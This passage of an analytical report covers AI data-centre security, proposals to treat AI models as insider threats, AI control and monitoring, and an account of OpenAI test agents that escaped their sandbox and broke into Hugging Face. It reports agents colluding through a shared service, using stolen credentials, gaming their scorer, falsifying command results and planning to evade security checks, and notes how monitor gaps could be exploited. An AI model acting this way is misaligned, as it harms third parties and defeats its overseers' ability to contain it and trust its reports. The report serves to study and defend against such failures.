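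A courier who delivers one terabyte on drives in ten hours achieves an average of 222 megabits per second, more than 200 times what a limit of one megabit per second allows. But a training run that normally exchanges updates every few seconds could do so only once or twice a day. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges as a speculative possibility for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. They accept that the rule may make training across sites impossible, and ask whether a long-distance connection could ever be safe enough to replace the drives.

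### The cost to research

The ban on interactive coding may be the rule that researchers notice most. Much of the work on a model involves changing a line of code, looking at the result and trying again. A researcher who can make ten changes in a day would need ten days if testing and signing each one took a day. The draft softens this by allowing quick, unsigned experiments outside the enclaves. That is fine for work on small models but does not help anyone who has to examine the protected weights directly.

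Other burdens are ordinary but add up, such as working in a sealed room without a phone and never working from home. Thiergart said that the strict compartmentalisation of secret government programmes would be prohibitively expensive for AI companies, and that hardly any leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. The remote offices in the draft are one response to this reluctance to relocate. She also left open whether a company could serve customers at all from an SL5 system.

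Under the task force's approach, a company pays for a shielded hall and suitable chips now, but its researchers lose no speed until it activates SL5. It can put off activation until it has a model that justifies the slowdown. It risks waiting too long, since activation takes up to six months and a competitor that skips it keeps working at full speed.

### The distance still to cover

Developers would need much stronger security to meet the standard. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading companies were just completing SL2 and moving towards SL3. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to Faisal. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, but it had said in August that no frontier developer, itself included, had good enough security for such capable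 models. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest slow progress over a year and a half, with two more levels to reach by 2029.

The draft has at least reached the people who write official standards. The agenda NIST (2026) published in July for a workshop on data-centre security lists Thiergart in the same session as a RAND researcher working on SL3. Her group is also building mock SL5 data centres in co-ordination with leading AI companies, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart*.

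A narrower design may be ready sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that only run finished models, for uses such as national security and emergency response. They would combine strict partitioning, data diodes (devices that physically let data flow in only one direction), and mathematical proofs that critical parts behave as specified. RAND says they can be built today with proven technology. Much of what makes the SL5 draft difficult, including training across sites and constant new research code, doesn't arise in a facility that does no training. But such a facility would not protect a model during training, or the research that produced it.

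Others doubt that companies can reach SL5 alone. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat the security of these companies as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. The draft also suggests a role for government in vetting, and notes that government co-operation could give companies access to stronger encryptors and trusted chip suppliers.

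Outsiders may also be necessary for certification. Under version 0.1, a company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies that its Red Zones meet the rules. Even the NSA declared security measures complete that its auditors found unfinished, and an AI company in a close race would be under more pressure to do the same. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification provides any meaningful assurance.

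## Proposals to treat AI models as insiders

The draft SL5 standard describes misaligned models as a form of insider threat but has no safeguards specific to them. Three proposals from 2025 and 2026 develop this idea. One applies personnel security methods to AI, another explains why AI workers would strain the usual defences against insiders, and a third recommends that the US government extend its insider-threat programmes to models.

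### Personnel security for AI

Personnel security means vetting and supervising the people an organisation trusts. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define a human insider as a person who betrays an organisation's trust and may harm it. They say the definition also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". Martin once headed the British government's authority on personnel security, and Mercer studies AI agents at the Alan Turing Institute. They think specialists in personnel security and AI barely communicate, since few in either field pay attention to both AI and insider risk.

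Their definition excludes most employees, because they never betray anyone. The British authority used a similar definition until 2023, when it began to call everyone with authorised access an insider. The wider definition suits AI better, because a company must set a model's permissions before it knows how the model will behave.

Martin and Mercer compare human and AI insiders mainly on six characteristics: how deliberate the harm is, whether an outsider directs it, how well the insider hides it, when the insider turns, what access the insider has, and how competent the insider is. On timing, a human spy may arrive with hostile plans, as Ana Montes did, or turn later, as Robert Hanssen did. A model may likewise arrive with a hidden flaw from its training, or go wrong after deployment because an attacker feeds it hostile instructions or well-meaning developers keep changing its prompts. Some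 employees turn just before they leave. Martin and Mercer find no clear parallel in AI, because they think a model without self-awareness is unlikely to become hostile over being switched off. That reasoning is weak, because a model could resist a shutdown simply to finish its task.

Proposals to treat AI models as insiders predict that models will have access to more data than employees do, since companies use AI to process more than people can. A model might then get access to even more by telling an administrator that it needs the extra data to do its job.

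Martin and Mercer divide personnel security into checks before an organisation trusts someone, supervision afterwards, and foundations such as leadership and a good security culture. In their scheme, supervision and foundations apply to AI almost unchanged, but most of the early checks, which examine a person's history, do not. The nearest substitutes are tests, the developer's description of the model, and an examination of its training data. One advantage of testing over interviewing is that a company can ask a model a huge number of questions, perhaps in a single day. Martin and Mercer want such tests kept private so that nobody can prepare a model to pass them. They also suggest having models from different suppliers check one another's work.

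Their proposal borrows from personnel security. They acknowledge that many practices in that field have little research behind them, and that specialists still struggle to find reliable early signs of a human insider. Methods that work poorly on people may not work at all on models. They list only four known cases of AI insiders, mostly experiments, and can explain three without assuming that the model meant to deceive anyone.

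### The word "person" in US rules

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), Pistillo, Stix and colleagues reduce the US definition of an insider threat to two elements: an insider has authorised access, and takes actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not. They argue that AI models used by the government now meet both conditions. Most of the group work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

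Access is easier to establish than harmful actions. The Pentagon runs AI models on classified networks. Its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users, and the agents they create there may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. As evidence of harmful actions, Pistillo and colleagues rely mostly on tests in which models leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged work or tried to copy themselves to outside systems. In some tests models also lied or secretly gained access to tools they were not supposed to use, which would make an insider more dangerous and harder to catch. They conclude in the memorandum that the potential risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from staff.

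That fairly describes the possible harm, because a leaked file does the same damage whoever leaks it. But threats that cause the same harm can differ in how likely they are and in what would stop them. The two elements would also cover a faulty backup program that deletes files. A model differs from such a program because it can act on its own against its organisation's wishes, which the memorandum treats as half of the problem.

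Most US insider-threat rules refer only to people. Apollo Research's web edition of *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* cites a 2017 defence law and a Pentagon instruction that refer to "a person", and rules for contractors that refer to "personnel". CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* also describes an insider as a person. An agency could therefore comply fully with such rules even if its insider-threat programme never checked what its AI agents were doing. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that models may for this reason be a greater risk than staff, whom the programme does monitor.

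The gap between zero trust and treating AI models as insiders is smaller than it looks, because zero trust already covers AI models. But zero trust is mainly about access, while an insider-threat programme also assigns a team to compare separate reports about one suspect, which the FBI failed to do with Hanssen.

The memorandum asks the government for three things:

- Adversarial tests of each model in the setting where it will work.
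- Continuous monitoring that reports misaligned actions and blocks them promptly.
- Control measures that prevent harm from models that get past both the tests and the monitoring.

Only the control measures are designed on the assumption that the other defences have failed. Pistillo and colleagues also want the government to define which behaviour would disqualify a model from access, much as it has common guidelines for deciding whether a person may see classified information.

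### Broad access and large numbers

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that companies use very different kinds of security against outsiders and insiders. They rely mainly on fixed automatic rules against outsiders. For example, Facebook's software should never show a user a stranger's private messages, whatever the user types into a new post. No employee has to check each post, which would be impossible with so many users.

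Fixed rules are not enough for engineers, who need to change the software itself, so companies have people check one another. A second engineer reviews new code before it runs near sensitive data, and several people must approve a dangerous command. This takes a lot of work, but a company has far fewer engineers than users. The company can also dismiss an engineer who tries to break its defences, or have them arrested, so engineers get few chances to learn which attacks work. Shlegeris describes security against insiders and outsiders as a spectrum. Security staff also investigate strange activity by outsiders, and some companies give engineers tools that can perform only approved actions, like the interfaces RAND recommends for model weights.

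He argues that AI workers combine the hard parts of both problems, because they need the broad access of insiders and may be as numerous as outsiders. Suppose a company has 200 engineers who each make five code changes a day, and a colleague takes 15 minutes to review each change.

review time = 200 × 5 × 0.25 hours = 250 hours a day

That is an hour and a quarter for each engineer. The company then adds 5,000 AI agents, each making 20 changes a day.

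extra review time = 5,000 × 20 × 0.25 hours = 25,000 hours a day

Each engineer would need another 125 hours a day to review all of the agents' changes. Doubling their current review time would let them read one in a hundred.

The company could have other models read the rest, but it would then depend on those models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, warns that having one opaque model watch another can produce "nested black boxes". Using models from different suppliers helps only if they don't share blind spots, and models trained on much of the same text may well share some.

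Shlegeris says that security staff at AI companies often seem to imagine their future AI workers as outsiders, confined to a small, locked-down system. He suspects this will not work because the AI workers will need much wider access to do their jobs, though he says he may be wrong.

### The argument for AI control

The reasoning behind AI control has five steps:

1. Nobody can yet verify a model's aims.
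2. A developer therefore cannot rule out that a capable model has harmful ones.
3. A model with harmful aims and enough access could do serious damage.
4. Developers can find out what a model is able to do, and limit it, more reliably than they can find out what it is aiming at.
5. They should therefore limit the damage the model could do if its aims were bad.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but what they write does not always match what they are actually doing (Kahn, 2026, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents*). Good behaviour in a test is also weak evidence that a model is safe if the model can recognise the test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has harmful aims. A harmless model would pass the tests 99% of the time, and a harmful one would recognise most of them and pass 80% of the time. If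 the model passes, the chance that it has harmful aims falls only to about 8%.

chance of harmful aims after a pass = (0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 8%

The developer has learned very little. If a harmful model could not recognise the tests and passed only 5% of the time, a pass would reduce the chance that the model is harmful to about 0.6%. Better tests, or better ways of inspecting a model's internal activity, could therefore undermine step 1.

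Step 2 follows from step 1, but it is a modest claim. An employer cannot rule out that the receptionist is a spy, and most employers rightly do nothing about it. How much a developer should spend on safeguards depends on the possible harm, which varies with the model's job and is the subject of step 3. A model that summarises public documents and has no tools can do little damage, while one that writes a company's security software could do a great deal.

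Step 4 is the most doubtful. A developer can test its safeguards by having a red team act as a hostile model, but the team will try only the attacks it can think of. A more capable model may find others, and it might also hide some of its abilities during testing. Evidence that safeguards work therefore goes out of date as models improve. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026), which sets out Google DeepMind's plan for its own agents, accepts this. As models get better at hiding their reasoning, the company expects to rely less on reading it and more on analysing their behaviour and perhaps their inner workings. It would block the most dangerous actions before an agent takes them, instead of reviewing them afterwards.

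Even if steps 1 to 4 hold, a company could decide not to give a doubtful model the job at all, rather than deploy it and try to limit the damage. Martin and Mercer recommend "extreme caution" before any organisation deploys a fully autonomous system. Control measures could make companies less cautious if managers treat them as permission to use models they would otherwise have kept away from sensitive work.

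### From staged tests to real work

Much of the evidence that models would misuse their access comes from situations staged by researchers. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in such a test may not do so in real use. Researchers choose situations that are likely to elicit misconduct, so these tests can show that a model is capable of deception, but not how often it will deceive anyone in ordinary work.

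Google's model Gemini misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulations in one set of tests, but the rate fell to near zero as the simulations became more realistic, according to WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Tests AI Controls on One Million Agent Tasks* (2026). This suggests that unrealistic tests can exaggerate the problem. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind study, found that models usually misbehave less when they recognise that they are being tested, so tests can also understate it.

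A misconduct rate near zero may still matter to a company that uses agents heavily. If a model shows no misconduct in 1,000 realistic runs, its true rate could still be 0.3%, because a model with that rate would have about a 1 in 20 chance of showing none.

(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 5%

At that rate, a million real tasks would produce about 3,000 incidents. The company would need a million clean test runs to be equally confident that a million tasks would produce no more than about three.

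More recent evidence comes from agents that acted outside the tests they were in. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents powered by the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Neither case shows how often agents would do such things in ordinary office work, but both suggest that the danger is not confined to simulations. The argument for AI control does not depend on why the agents acted this way.

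### A tool or an insider

Some corporate IT administrators object that a model is a tool, the next step in automation after scripts and macros, and has no loyalties to betray. They say that calling it an insider confuses software with an employee. Martin and Mercer partly agree, arguing that a language model cannot lie as a person does because it neither knows nor cares whether what it says is true.

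The usual reply is that security rules do not depend on intent. The US definition of an insider threat, for example, includes harm done "unwittingly". A model is also harder to trust than a script. An engineer can trace what a traditional program did to a particular piece of code, but, as Nadella points out, nobody can trace a model's behaviour to specific training data or weights. A company therefore has to monitor and restrict a model in ways that are unnecessary for a simple script.

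The objection is stronger when it concerns responsibility. A company that calls its model a rogue insider may sound like the victim of an accident that it caused by giving the model too much access. Martin and Mercer note that there is no agreement on who should answer for harm done by an AI system. Nadella says that companies cannot outsource responsibility for what AI does on their behalf, and that a supplier's assurances do not relieve them of it. A company can accept this responsibility and still design its security as if the model were an insider.

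### How much access AI workers need

Another objection is that an AI worker's permissions can be narrower than any employee's. An agent can request access to each row of a database separately, which would be too tedious for a person. A company can also divide a job among agents, so that one writes code in a sandbox and another tests it, while neither can release it to customers. Most software companies already deny their developers full control of live systems, although the developers would work faster with it. The model can also run on separate computers from its tools, which would leave the agent with no legitimate route to its own weights.

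The case for broader access is mainly economic. When an agent lacks a permission, a person has to approve the request. If a job needs 40 approvals and each takes ten minutes, the agent spends almost seven hours waiting, even if its own work takes only a few minutes. A company with close competitors will want to remove that delay. It could have software approve the requests automatically, but the software would need a way to distinguish reasonable requests from unreasonable ones.

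Four Flynn, Google DeepMind's vice-president of security and privacy, told Kahn that permissions based on job roles may not work for agents, because one agent may do work that belongs to many roles and it may be unclear which employee it is working for. He wants permissions that change with the task, so that an agent could open a database for one task and lose access to it minutes later. An agent might then have less access than an employee at any given moment, but over a week it might gain access to more of the company's systems than any employee does. Each time, the permission system would have to judge correctly what the agent was doing and what it needed.

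Narrow permissions can also allow more than their designers intended. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI agents that were supposed only to read the web found a way to write to it. Nadella wants the controls on a model to be outside it, consistent with a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. External controls should stop an agent from rewriting its permissions, but not from using them in ways nobody foresaw.

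The disagreement arises partly because the two sides consider agents with different jobs. An agent that sorts invoices needs access to little besides the invoices, so fixed rules can provide most of the security. Shlegeris is concerned with agents that do an AI company's engineering and research, which have to read, change and run large amounts of code. The SL5 draft would keep their unreviewed code away from the weights, but this would not stop an agent from designing bad experiments.

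### Accidents and malice

Another objection is that companies should prepare for agents that make mistakes rather than agents that intend harm, because mistakes cause far more trouble. Shah and Flynn write that Google DeepMind analysed a million coding-agent tasks and found that most of the events its monitor flagged involved no hostile intent and often resulted from misunderstanding or overeagerness.

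The events a monitor detects are a poor guide to the ones it misses, because a saboteur tries to avoid the monitor and a careless agent doesn't. Suppose a company's agents cause 1,000 accidents and 50 acts of sabotage in a year, and its monitor catches 90% of the accidents but only 10% of the sabotage. Sabotage would then make up less than 1% of the detected events but about 31% of the missed ones.

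| | Accidents | Sabotage | Sabotage as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1,000 | 50 | 4.8% |
| What the monitor caught | 900 | 5 | 0.6% |

The company would underestimate the ratio of sabotage to accidents by a factor of about nine. This does not show that any real company has undetected sabotage, since harmless agents would also leave a record full of accidents.

Many safeguards work against both accidents and sabotage. A backup restores files whether an agent deleted them by mistake or on purpose, and an agent without access to a database cannot damage it either way. Some cheaper measures help only with accidents. For example, asking an agent to confirm that it wants to delete a folder may catch a misunderstanding but will not stop sabotage. A company with a limited budget could reasonably start with safeguards that address both, then add measures aimed only at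 a hostile model where sabotage would do the most harm.

### Who has adopted the idea

Google DeepMind has published the most detailed plan, which is still labelled version 0.1. It treats agents working inside Google as potential insider threats. Flynn told Kahn in June 2026 that the company had already put a significant part of the plan in place, including work on access control and monitoring of models' written reasoning.

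The company measures its monitoring partly by coverage, the share of agents' activity that it monitors, and recall, the share of misaligned behaviour within that activity that it catches. If it monitored 90% of activity and caught 80% of the misaligned behaviour there, it would catch 72% of all misaligned behaviour.

share caught = coverage × recall = 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%

The figure would be lower if agents misbehaved more often in the unmonitored tenth, and a hostile agent that knew about the gap would have reason to do so. Shah and Flynn also say that agents receive permissions according to their verified behaviour, so trust grows in small steps. This works well for an agent whose faults appear early, but a patient agent could behave well until it had the access it wanted.

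In October 2026, Microsoft's Nadella publicly urged companies to assume that a model is compromised and contain it from the start, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. He wants tamper-proof records of every meaningful action and an "emergency brake" that lets an authorised person stop a model in the middle of a task. The following month, according to *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026), he told an audience in Sydney that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. Nadella says only that companies are beginning to apply these principles. Anthropic plans to have AI search its development records for suspicious behaviour by both human and AI insiders.

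The US government has only partly adopted the idea. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 told agencies to guard advanced models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, which treats the models as something to protect from outsiders (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). CISA's revised insider-threat guide, published in September, has new material on the use of AI to manipulate or deceive people, but no broader assessment of AI's role in insider incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide With New Mitigation Advice*). The guide also draws attention to "machine identities", the accounts and credentials that programs use (SecureWorld, 2026, *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*).

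In October, NIST, CISA and the NSA listed ten practices for handling incidents with rogue AI agents, from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The practices are voluntary, so they do not require any agency to include AI models in its insider-threat programme.

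## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were insiders at OpenAI, where they misused access the company had given them, but outsiders at Hugging Face, where they used other people's credentials. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's technical report and an outside investigation both came out on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

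### The purpose of the test

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and an unreleased research model trained to be very persistent. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a "flag", which proves that the attack worked. OpenAI uses such results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

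OpenAI ran the test without several safeguards that its customers' agents have, because a safeguard that stops a model from attacking software also lowers its score. It switched off the classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous hacking. The agents also lacked the usual standing instructions to stay within bounds, and no second model reviewed their risky actions. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur, told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that this kind of testing is "totally normal". But without those safeguards, OpenAI was relying mainly on the sandbox to contain agents whose hacking skill was still unknown.

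Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed among themselves.

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up in the agents' discussion as any other task. Agents also became more likely to join the discussion the longer they worked. Removing the broken tasks would have removed much of the temptation to cheat, but ordinary work also contains impossible tasks, and nobody can remove all of them in advance.

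### Warnings from May to early July

The agents eventually got out through a shared internal service that OpenAI had provided to let them install software packages. They had been misusing it for two months.

On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not reach. It tried to get online through the package service and failed. Four days later another agent left a note on the service asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. On 26 May some of them reached the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

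On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool alerted staff the next day to suspicious activity on the internal network. Staff traced it to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents kept control for another week, until their traffic crashed the service on 4 July.

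This time OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. The new version came online early on 6 July, and the tests resumed the next day. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents were on the internet again.

OpenAI's mistake resembles one US officials made in 2014, when they expelled one intruder from the personnel office's network and missed another. OpenAI closed the routes it had found, then restarted the test with equally persistent agents and the same impossible tasks. Its staff also failed to connect the warnings. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its importance, although one team had seen it in May and responders had seen it in June. The FBI made a similar mistake with Robert Hanssen, when nobody compared the separate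 reports about him.

### The break-in

The outside investigators were two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new tests. Roughly 1,200 of them (1,206, according to CPO Magazine) found a new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The unreleased model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

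The agents suspected that Hugging Face held material about their tasks. On 10 July, one of them found 14 users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them with the others. The next day, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their code on its servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access to several groups of machines. They copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. One agent also proposed a change to the company's private code, but the change never reached the live site.

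Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. The company found no evidence that the attackers had altered its public models and datasets. It said an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion, and that it had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI.

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. Activity had already fallen sharply because many agents, including the most important organisers, had all stopped at about 01:30 the previous day. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, but does not know why. The attack might have gone considerably further if they had kept running.

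### Nine days to recognise its own agents

| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 | Agents first run their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 | Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
| 19 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alarm about activity on its own network |
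| 20 | OpenAI connects the two incidents and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

Agents' activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure, not at Hugging Face, set off the alarm on 19 July. Some of these agents, running on another unreleased model, had found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator control of the package service. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the break-in. If the agents had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone, the company might have taken much longer to recognise them.

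Its response on the day was also slow against an attacker that works at machine speed. The alarm came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm.

An OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

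### What each safeguard presumed

OpenAI says it designed the environment to prevent uncontrolled network traffic and balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. The safeguards varied considerably in how much they accounted for an agent actively trying to defeat them.

| Safeguard | Did it presume a hostile agent? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Partly; it confined the agent but trusted the services around it | Some agents took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes |
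| No direct internet access | Partly; it did not allow for an agent turning a trusted service against it | Agents went online through that service |
| Separation between agents | No; they all used the same package service | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages |
| Network monitoring | Yes; it looked for signs of intrusion | It raised alarms in June and July |
| Staff response in June | Apparently not | Staff let the test continue |
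| Monitoring of agents' written reasoning | Yes, but OpenAI used it mainly on coding work | It was not running on this test |
| Classifiers and the reviewing model | Yes; they look for dangerous requests and actions | OpenAI ran the test without them |

The package service was the weakest point. It had connections that the agents lacked, and OpenAI let all of them use it because it was an internal tool, which is not a sufficient reason to grant access under zero trust.

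Most of the safeguards that assumed hostility were off or in use elsewhere. The network monitoring worked in June, but the staff who received its alarm seem to have expected a hacking test to produce some hacking. That expectation would make almost any alarm from such a test easy to dismiss. It would have helped to decide beforehand which actions were outside the test, such as taking over a service that other people used, and to stop the run automatically if one occurred.

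### What would have contained the harm

Saxe suggested to Stokel-Walker that OpenAI should have isolated the test environment, though he did not know the details of its set-up. The company could have filled a package store in advance and then disconnected it. An agent that took over the store would still have had no route to the internet. Some agents would have failed because they needed a package that nobody had included, but that seems a minor drawback in a test of hacking ability. OpenAI later removed the service from this environment and at first denied the agents' programs all outbound access.

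Giving each agent a separate copy of the service would also have reduced the harm, because each discovery would have stayed with the agent that made it. The agent that found the 14 credentials on 10 July also found the first way to extract private data from Hugging Face the following morning, and hundreds of other agents then built on its work.

Stopping the run on 27 June would not have been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because agents from later runs carried it out. But if staff had treated the alarm as a break-in, they could have discovered a week earlier that the agents controlled the service, and asked what the message board was for.

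An outbound bandwidth limit, which might protect model weights from theft, would have done little to stop these agents, because they mainly had to send out short commands. At one megabit per second, an agent could send 125 commands of 1,000 characters every second. Much of the stolen data, including one private file of 731 megabytes, travelled the other way, into OpenAI.

OpenAI could probably have kept the standing instructions without spoiling the test. It has since run ExploitGym with the instructions and software its commercial agents use, and in preliminary experiments the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the test fell by a factor of up to 100 or more. If the number of attackers fell in proportion, 700 would become seven. Seven agents that shared their discoveries could still do serious damage, so the test would need a closed environment even with the instructions in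 place.

Better security at Hugging Face would also have limited the harm. The agents got into one part of its system and from there gained administrator powers over several others, which suggests that some accounts had more access than they needed. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it within days, but OpenAI can't count on its agents' next target to do the same.

### Investigators who relied on a suspect's model

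METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning. Most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face, to do much of the reading. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to the model.

The investigators acknowledged reasons to doubt GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and the team did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. For example, when an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no case of the model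 lying to them, but said it might have done so without their noticing. They also worried that reading so many records of agents helping one another might make the model more inclined to help other agents.

This matters most for findings that something did not happen. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct, and none that tried. Suppose three agents did try, and the model overlooks one such case in three at random.

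chance of missing all three = (1/3)³ ≈ 4%

Random error is therefore unlikely to have hidden three warnings. But if GPT-5.6 Sol systematically misread such passages, it could have missed all three, and running it again would not help. Investigators could check for this by adding invented transcripts that contain a warning and counting how many the model finds. They could also use another company's model, as Martin and Mercer suggest for checking AI insiders, although OpenAI might hesitate to show its unreleased models' reasoning to a competitor.

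Some of the evidence depends less on the model's judgement. The investigators read many messages themselves, and OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 of the agents' actions, which broadly matched the investigators' reconstruction. The analysis also traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that posted them. Although the model did the tracing, this result makes it unlikely that OpenAI left out a large share of the relevant agents.

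Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called it a "slop-vestigation". He concluded that we don't yet have good ways to understand or oversee what large groups of agents are doing and what they are trying to achieve.

OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the later attack on its own systems. The investigators could not run the unreleased model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and they did not examine how its behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes a removal, and that OpenAI was forthcoming and twice invited the team back. But METR also acknowledges that fear of discouraging companies from calling in outsiders affected some of its drafting and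 editing judgements.

Shortly before this inquiry began, METR listed what a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would need to be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar behaviour, among other things, but METR could do neither in this case. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive". The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes, has to an airline, and thought the law might have to require it after serious incidents. An investigation by invitation is much better than none, but the company under investigation decides what the investigators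 may look at.

### Test scores and other motives

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, thinks the agents were simply cheating on a test. "It's not gone rogue," he told Stokel-Walker. OpenAI likewise calls the behaviour reward hacking, which means getting a reward in a way the task's designers did not intend.

The agents' reasoning mostly supports this. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at the peak of recruitment. It found that 97 wanted information about the program that would score them or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Many agents could already work out the correct flags without solving their tasks. But they believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and fail them for using the wrong method, so they joined the attack in the hope of finding a way to fool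 it. OpenAI had never installed such a check, and these agents could have received full marks by submitting those flags.

The more worrying interpretation focuses on what the agents were willing to do for a score. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour so far outside what OpenAI intended, though not if it implies that the model had malicious goals of its own. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, calls the incident "a major warning shot" that may be the last.

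Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed restraint. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

Some of the agents' actions are hard to explain as the pursuit of their own scores. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 gave helping other agents as a reason. Several risked or gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could benefit only the others. Many of those already thought they had failed, and one described its "utility" as "maybe already near zero". They kept working for the group even though an agent that cared only about its own score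 would have had no reason to continue. This suggests that they had learned to help other agents as well as to seek scores.

The evidence on concealment is mixed. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents falsified some of the recorded results of their own commands. The cases METR found were small trials meant to deceive the automated scorer. Agents also often planned how to evade automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. They discussed their cheating openly in their written reasoning, which an agent with a secret long-term plan would have reason to avoid. A model that hid such a plan well would leave little trace of it, but everything in these transcripts can be explained without one.

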